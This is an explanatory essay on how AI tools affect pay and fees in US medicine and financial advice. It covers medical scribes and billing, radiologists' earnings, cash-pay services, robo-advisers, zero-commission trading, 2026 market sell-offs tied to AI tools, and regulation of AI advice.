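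Not all insurers lose from this. Medicare pays private plans to cover many older Americans, and it pays more for patients with more serious diagnoses, so a thorough note can raise a plan's income at taxpayers' expense. Insurers that cover employees get no such extra payment and will try to pay doctors less. Cigna announced that from October 2025 it would pay some doctors one billing level lower for their most expensive visits when the diagnosis on the claim did not seem to justify the charge. Doctors could send in their records to get the money back. The policy applies whether or not AI wrote the note, but AI gives insurers more reason to adopt such rules.

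If notes keep getting longer, insurers may stop treating them as evidence of complex care and lower the fee for all doctors, including those who do not use a scribe. Doctors and insurers would then have paid for software and be in roughly the same financial position as before. CMS's efficiency adjustment will not lower fees to reflect the time that scribes save, because it exempts office visits.

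### Why radiologists are still doing well

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. By the end of 2025 the FDA had cleared roughly 1,000 AI devices for radiology, far more than for any other specialty. That year US training programs offered a record 1,208 places for new diagnostic radiologists. The average radiologist earned about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, or roughly 9% more after inflation.

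Radiologists must be earning more by reading more scans, or because hospitals and private insurers pay them more than Medicare does, since Medicare's prices have not risen enough to explain the increase. AuntMinnie's *Medicare updates 2026* reports that the 2026 changes in relative values lower Medicare payments for radiology by 2%, combining a 1% gain for scans in imaging centers with a 3% loss on radiologists' fees in hospitals. The American College of Radiology reports that CMS expected its proposals for 2027 to add 2%, but the lower conversion factor would take away about as much.

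One explanation is that reading scans is only part of the job. In one study it took up 36% of radiologists' time, and the rest went to work such as supervising scans, doing procedures and talking to other doctors. If AI halved the reading time, it would free only 18% of their time. This fits Autor and Thompson's model, in which pay rises when machines take over the inexpert part of a job, except that reading scans requires expertise.

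Demand has grown too. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the 2000s, radiologists read scans much faster, and doctors ordered many more of them. Chatbots could add to demand, since the one in the Sichuan hospital trial led patients to have more tests. In 2025 the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research group linked to the American College of Radiology, projected that Americans' use of imaging would grow by 17% to 27% by 2055. It also projected that the number of radiologists would grow by about 26% over that period, even without more training places.

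The law also protects radiologists. Most cleared tools look for one or two conditions, such as a stroke or a broken bone, and leave a doctor to read the scan and sign the report. A hospital that wanted AI to read ordinary chest X-rays without a doctor would need a tool authorized for that, an insurer willing to cover mistakes and a way to bill for the reading. Medicare's fee for interpreting a scan pays for a physician's work.

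A shortage of radiologists is probably the best explanation for their pay in 2025 and 2026. Training a medical graduate in radiology takes at least five years, and hospitals with unread scans bid against each other for the available doctors. The shortage also explains why pay rose while many hospitals used little or no AI. The other explanations matter more for future pay. If AI could lawfully read a large share of scans alone, it would relieve the shortage, and pay could fall even if radiologists' other tasks remained just as valuable.

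So far, there is little sign that AI itself has made radiologists richer. A radiologist who reads 20% more scans with AI's help brings in 20% more in fees, but many radiologists work for hospitals or for companies owned by private equity funds. These employers collect the fees and decide whether to share them.

### Patients who pay cash and doctors on salaries

Patients have more bargaining power when they pay the whole price themselves. Laser eye surgery, which insurance rarely covers, has cost around $2,000 to $2,500 an eye for about two decades, so its price has fallen after inflation while the lasers have improved. Patients can take their time and compare advertised prices, as people choosing term life insurance could, but someone having a heart attack cannot.

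Medicare sets the fee for basic cataract surgery, but since May 2005 patients have been able to pay extra for lenses that also let them read without glasses, and since 2007 for lenses that correct astigmatism. Andy Corley, whose company made such lenses, told Walton that "noncovered services are subject to the free market." These extras let surgeons recover some of the income Medicare took away. But a patient choosing a lens the day before surgery can't easily shop around, and depends on the surgeon's advice about whether the better lens is worth the extra money.

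Patients also pay directly for some medical AI. RadNet, which runs imaging centers across the US, has charged women $40 for an AI analysis of their mammogram that insurance does not cover. The price is low, like Doctronic's $4 prescription renewals, but it is added to the ordinary fee for the mammogram. The price can fall only if women compare imaging centers, and most go where their doctor sends them.

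Where doctors earn salaries, their employers gain the time that AI saves. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial there with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) used AI to choose which mammograms needed two readers and which needed one. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method.

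The radiologists were not paid per reading, so the public health service gained the time saved without revising a fee. It could use that time to shorten waiting lists or hire fewer radiologists. An American clinic that pays one radiologist to read each mammogram has no second reading to cut, and Medicare would pay it the same fee even if AI halved the reading time.

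## Who gains in financial advice?

American investors pay their own financial advisers, and no insurer or government sets the price. The law also lets companies sell investment advice entirely through software. Since about 2010, this advice has been available for roughly a quarter of what a human adviser charges. If a cheap alternative were enough to bring professional fees down, advisers' fees should have fallen by now.

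### A fee that grows by itself

Most American advisory firms charge mainly a percentage of the client's portfolio, typically about 1% a year, so the fee depends on the market and not on the adviser's hours.

Suppose a client has $500,000, earns 5% a year before fees, and adds or withdraws nothing for 20 years. An annual fee of 1% is $5,000 in the first year and about $10,500 in the twentieth. If the adviser spends 20 hours on the account in the first year, that is $250 an hour. If AI later cuts the work to 10 hours a year, the adviser will earn more than $1,000 an hour in the twentieth year, although the client never agreed to an increase.

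| Yearly fee | Total fees over 20 years | Portfolio after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,327,000 |
| 0.25% | $40,000 | $1,265,000 |
| 1% | $149,000 | $1,096,000 |

Suppose two clients each invest $500,000 for 20 years and earn 5% a year before fees. The client who pays a 1% annual fee ends up with about $169,000 less than the one who pays 0.25%. Extra fees account for $109,000 of the difference, and the rest is the growth that money would have earned. A 1% fee takes a fifth of a 5% return, though it sounds small because advisers quote it as a share of the portfolio.

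Advisers charge wealthy clients a lower percentage of their assets but far more in dollars. In *Fee Compression and Rising Service Demands Cause Advisors to Adjust Pricing Structure*, a survey by the research firm Cerulli, advisers expected to charge an average of 1.25% on $100,000 by 2026 and about 0.66% on more than $10 million. At those rates, a client with $100,000 would pay $1,250 a year and one with $10 million would pay about $66,000. The larger account may involve trusts and complicated taxes, but it can hardly take 53 times as many hours, so fees depend much more on clients' wealth than on advisers' costs.

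### How share trading became free

Fifty years ago, a private investor in the US paid a few hundred dollars to buy or sell shares. Brokers charged fixed rates until May 1, 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, abolished them. Prices then fell, as Kelleher (2019) recounts in Fortune. Charles Schwab, then a newcomer, charged $70 a trade. Online brokers charged about $14.95 in the 1990s and later about $4.95. In October 2019 Schwab cut its commission to zero, and its main rivals followed within days.

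TD Ameritrade, one of those rivals, expected to lose $220 million to $240 million in revenue a quarter, or about 15% of its total. Its shares fell 26% in a day, according to Kiplinger's *Schwab, TD Ameritrade, E\*Trade, Fidelity Go Commission-Free*. Schwab had much less to lose because commissions made up only about 5% of its revenue. It bought TD Ameritrade the following year.

Brokers now earn money in ways that clients notice less. Almost half of Charles Schwab's $23.9 billion revenue in 2025 was net interest, much of which comes from lending or investing the cash that clients leave in their accounts. Another $6.5 billion came from fees for funds and managed portfolios. Trading firms paid Schwab $1.9 billion for sending them its clients' orders.

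Suppose a client leaves $20,000 in cash, on which the broker earns 4% and pays the client 0.1%. The broker makes $780 a year, about as much as it would have made from 158 trades at $4.95. A client who trades ten times a year saves $49.50 in commissions and may not notice the $780.

Clients still gained overall. Schwab's total revenue in 2025 was about 0.2% of the $11.9 trillion its clients held at year-end, or $1,000 on a $500,000 account. Commissions could fall to zero because brokers offer much the same trades and customers could choose by price. A company with an AI financial planner could also offer it free and make money from the client's cash or from the funds the planner recommends.

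### What happened to the robo-advisers

Automated portfolio services, or "robo-advisers," ask customers about their goals and tolerance for risk, then buy a mix of low-cost funds and rebalance it. Betterment and Wealthfront, among the first, charged 0.25% a year. Personal Capital combined software with human advisers and charged up to 0.89%.

Robo-advisers' customers mostly had small accounts. At the end of 2017, Betterment managed about $12 billion for 306,000 customers and Wealthfront $9 billion for 171,000, an average of about $39,000 and $53,000 per customer. A human adviser charging 1% would earn about $390 a year from the average Betterment customer, too little to pay for more than an hour or two of work. So the robo-advisers mainly served people whom human advisers would have turned away.

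Small accounts were not very profitable for the robo-advisers either. At a 0.25% fee, the average Betterment customer brought in about $98 a year, so a company that spent $300 on advertising per customer would need about three years to recover it. BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase left the business between 2023 and 2024, the first two by transferring their customers' accounts to other firms. Wealthfront survived partly by offering cash accounts, which brought in most of its revenue by the time it went public in December 2025.

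Schwab's robo-adviser charged no advisory fee but kept part of each portfolio in cash, on which Schwab earned interest. If a $50,000 portfolio holds 10% in cash and the broker earns 2.5% on that cash, the broker makes $125 a year, the same as a 0.25% fee. In 2022 Schwab paid $187 million to settle SEC charges that it had not told clients how holding this cash would reduce their returns. It neither admitted nor denied the charges. As in Erlei's experiments, whoever ran the software chose whose income to put first.

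Human advisers' fees hardly moved during these years. Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, reported 2020 survey data showing a median fee of about 1% on a $1 million portfolio. The researchers saw no general decline, and fees on larger portfolios had risen slightly since 2018. Robo-advisers could invest money as well as many human advisers, but they did not help with a divorce, an inheritance or the decision to retire. AI tools can now discuss all of these, which makes them a closer substitute for human advisers than robo-advisers were.

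### The quality of the advice

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar trained people to pose as clients and sent them to financial advisers. Some said they had been chasing investments that had recently done well, some held a lot of their employer's stock, and some held a diversified set of low-fee index funds that left the adviser little to improve. The advisers generally failed to correct clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that were profitable for advisers. They encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to people who already had the index funds.

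An adviser who replaces a client's good, cheap fund with an expensive one is overtreating. If the new fund costs 0.65 percentage points more a year, the client loses almost as much as they would by paying an adviser 1% a year instead of 0.25%. Schoar told Congress that clients' ignorance also makes it hard for honest advisers to compete, because others can attract clients with exaggerated claims.

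Advisers who earn only an asset-based fee have less reason to push expensive funds, but they have a conflict of interest when a client considers withdrawing money. If a client with $500,000 uses $200,000 to pay off a mortgage, an adviser charging 1% a year sees the fee drop from $5,000 to $3,000. An independent AI tool, whose provider would earn the same either way, could check the adviser's recommendation for almost nothing.

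Software also helps some investors more than others. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi's *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019) studies a free tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. The tool used a customer's current shares to calculate a mix with a better balance of risk and return, and let the customer make all the necessary trades with one click.

The investors who gained most from the brokerage's free tool had held only one or two stocks, which is very risky. They roughly doubled the number of stocks they owned, their portfolios became much less volatile, and their returns improved. Investors who already held more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer. Their average returns did not improve, but they traded more and paid more in trading fees, so the brokerage earned more from customers who got little out of the tool.

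To check whether the tool caused these changes, D'Acunto and colleagues used days when the brokerage's advisers phoned customers to promote it. They compared customers who answered and tried the tool during the call with customers whom advisers called the same day but could not reach. The results held up, although customers who try a new tool during a sales call may be unusually ready to change their portfolios. The tool also reduced, but did not eliminate, common mistakes such as selling winning stocks too early and keeping losing ones.

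### AI tools and two sell-offs

On February 10, 2026, Altruist, a Los Angeles company that holds client accounts for independent advisers, added tax planning to its AI assistant, Hazel. Altruist said the tool could produce a personalized tax strategy within minutes. That day LPL Financial's shares fell 8.3%, Raymond James's 7% and Schwab's 6.4%, according to Reuters' *US brokerages fall as AI-driven rout extends to financials*. The sell-off spread to Britain, where shares in the wealth manager St James's Place fell 13%, as Giannotti (2026) reported in *What is Altruist?*

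The reaction was odd in one respect, because Altruist was selling the tool to advisers, and saving them time would raise their profits if fees stayed the same. Investors may have expected tax planning, one of the harder parts of the job, to stop being scarce. Altruist also competes directly with Schwab to hold the accounts of advisers' clients.

The share prices implied only a small fall in fees. For a firm with $100 million in revenue and a profit margin of 29%, about the median for advisory firms, a permanent 7% drop in profit would cost about $2 million a year. That is equivalent to cutting a 1% fee to 0.98%. A one-in-ten chance that fees will fall by a fifth would have about the same effect on the firm's value.

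Kelly (2026) reported in *AI fears dog broker-dealer shares in 2026* that LPL's shares were down 21% for the year by July 1. A second sell-off came on September 22, after consumers quickly took up Muse, an AI agent from Meta. Muse already worked with PayPal and with Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. Kelly (2026) reported in *Fear of Meta’s Muse whacks share prices of financial advice firms* that LPL and Schwab each lost more than 6%. Devin Ryan, an analyst at Citizens, told The Wall Street Journal that agents could also move clients' idle cash to better uses. That would threaten the interest income that made commission-free trading possible.

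Advisers have also been getting more tools. A week before the September sell-off, Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Advisors, with Schwab as the only partner that holds client accounts (Salinger, 2026, *Claude has entered the chat. Will tens of thousands of RIAs reply?*). The tool moves data between the programs an adviser already uses and does routine work in them. Advisers pay by usage. In November Altruist added an agent that helps advisers write financial plans, which competes with established planning software such as eMoney and MoneyGuidePro (InvestmentNews, 2026, *Altruist launches AI financial planning agent*).

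Older software companies want a share of the money too. Orion, whose system many advisers use to track portfolios, plans to charge other vendors $24,000 to $240,000 a year for access to the data, according to InvestmentNews' *Orion announces new integration fees for vendors* (2026). A vendor serving 100 advisory firms would have to recover up to $2,400 a year from each to cover the top fee. Athey and Scott Morton warned about this kind of bottleneck, though here the company that controls the records holds it, rather than the company that makes the AI.

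Vanguard, the fund manager known for low fees, agreed in August to buy Altruist for a reported $4 billion and completed the purchase on December 1 (EconoTimes' *Vanguard Completes Altruist Acquisition, Keeps Altruist Business Standalone* (2026)). Vanguard already offers the public a service that combines software with human advisers for about 0.30% a year, while Altruist supplies tools to independent advisers, many of whom charge three times as much.

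### What advisers charged in 2026

In the most recent survey, InvestmentNews' *The 2026 Advisor Benchmarking Study is live* (2026), 86% of 61 advisory firms left their fees unchanged in fiscal 2025. The surveyed firms' assets grew by 16.6%, of which 12.4 percentage points came from rising markets. The median operating margin was 29.4%, and margins were the widest since 2021.

Owners received 56.4% of revenue, the highest share in the survey's history, while technology spending, which goes to software vendors, took 4.5%. The median lead adviser, the person the client talks to, held only a 2% stake in the firm after 15 years. These figures support the view that owners gain, but most of the gain came from the stock market, and technology was the fastest-rising cost.

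AI may do less for owners than these margins suggest, because new clients are scarce. The number of clients grew by only 2.5%, the slowest rate in eight years. If AI lets advisers serve 50% more clients, a firm growing at that rate will need more than 16 years to fill the extra capacity. It could fill it sooner by cutting its fee to attract clients, or it could employ fewer people instead. *For advisory practices, the record 39% profits come with a big risk* (Salinger, 2026) describes the same gap between profits and growth in a separate survey of more than 170 firms.

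A larger survey gives a somewhat different picture of fees. Datos Insights questioned 491 advisers in early 2026 for Envestnet, which sells planning software. According to Envestnet's *Average Financial Planning Retainer Fee Surges 52% Since 2023* (2026), 53% had raised their fees in the past year. But the average asset-based fee fell from 1.05% in 2023 to 0.96%, while the average yearly retainer, a fixed amount for ongoing advice, rose from $4,484 to $6,815.

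The two surveys cover different years and different kinds of advisers, so both could be right. Datos Insights also redesigned its questions between editions, which makes its comparison with 2023 less reliable. Even if the asset-based fee did fall by that much, a client whose portfolio grew by just 9.4% would pay as many dollars as before.

Retainers would suit clients with growing portfolios. At the average fees in the Datos survey, a retainer is cheaper than a percentage fee for anyone with more than about $710,000, and it doesn't rise automatically with the market. But The Daily Upside (2025) reported Cerulli's estimate that retainers and fees for one-off plans made up only about 2% of advisers' pay.

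### Rules for AI advice

In the US, a business that gives investment advice for pay generally has to register with the SEC or a state and act in its clients' interest. Betterment and Wealthfront registered and gave advice through software. A licensed person doesn't have to approve each recommendation, the way a doctor must approve most prescriptions. Licensing therefore protects financial advisers much less than it protects doctors or lawyers.

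Regulators have mostly applied these existing rules to AI. In 2024 two small advisory firms paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In 2023 the SEC had proposed a stricter rule that would have required brokers and advisers to remove conflicts of interest from software that steers customers, or neutralize their effects. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so firms can still often deal with a conflict by disclosing it, though clients may not read or understand the disclosure.

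It is less clear how the rules apply to a general-purpose assistant. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions can argue that it is not in the business of investment advice, but the argument is weaker if the chatbot recommends particular funds for a user's savings and then buys them. Britain has created a middle category called "targeted support." Since April 2026, it has let authorized firms suggest products to groups of customers in similar circumstances without giving each customer full advice, which should make cheap automated guidance easier to sell.

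### Reassurance or inertia?

Advisers say that clients pay for reassurance and discipline, especially in a crash. The economists Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny made a similar argument in 2015. In their model, investors feel safer taking risks with someone they trust, so a trusted adviser can charge more than a rival without earning better returns. Clients benefit too, because otherwise they would keep too much of their money out of the stock market.

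An adviser can save a client a lot of money by preventing panic selling. Suppose an investor would sell $300,000 of shares at the bottom of a crash and buy them back after prices had risen 25%, missing a gain of $75,000. If the crash came halfway through the 20-year example, that $75,000 would have grown to about $119,000 by the end. Preventing one such sale would recover about 70% of the $169,000 extra cost of a 1% fee, and preventing two would more than cover it. A client who would never have panicked gets at most peace of mind for that money. Clients can't know in advance whether they would panic, and afterwards they can't tell what they would have done without the adviser.

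However, the evidence that advisers provide this discipline is weak. In Mullainathan and colleagues' study, advisers encouraged clients to chase returns. The trust model predicts this, because a trusted adviser attracts more money by going along with clients' beliefs than by correcting them. The Indian brokerage's software reduced similar mistakes, but nobody has shown that a chatbot can calm a frightened investor as well as a familiar person can.

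Inertia better explains why the fee has stayed steady. In the Datos survey, 79% of advisers had the firm that holds the client's money deduct the fee directly, up from 27% in 2020. These clients never write a check for $10,000, and the fee's growth is easy to overlook in a rising market. Changing advisers means paperwork and an awkward conversation, sometimes with a friend. The round 1% fee also resembles the 3% that home sellers long offered to buyers' agents.

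Reassurance alone does not explain a 1% fee, because Vanguard sells access to a human adviser for less than a third of that. Some clients of a 1% adviser also get tax and estate planning, or value that particular person enough to pay the difference. But most of them probably did not compare the two services before choosing the more expensive one, because that much comparison would have forced more than the 14% of firms that adjusted their fees in fiscal 2025 to do so.

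Inertia cannot explain why new clients agree to pay 1%. They may trust a friend's recommendation, or assume that all advisers cost about the same. In Cerulli's research, asset-based fees were the most popular arrangement, preferred by 36% of investors, followed by a platform with no advisory fee. Many investors seem comfortable with a fee that is deducted automatically, whether the adviser's work takes 20 hours or 10.

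Inertia weakens when a client dies, because the heirs have to decide what to do with the money. In the Datos survey, 55% of advisers said they were building relationships with clients' children, up from 32% in 2023. The children are more likely than their parents to have asked an AI system about money first, and they may ask it what fee is reasonable.
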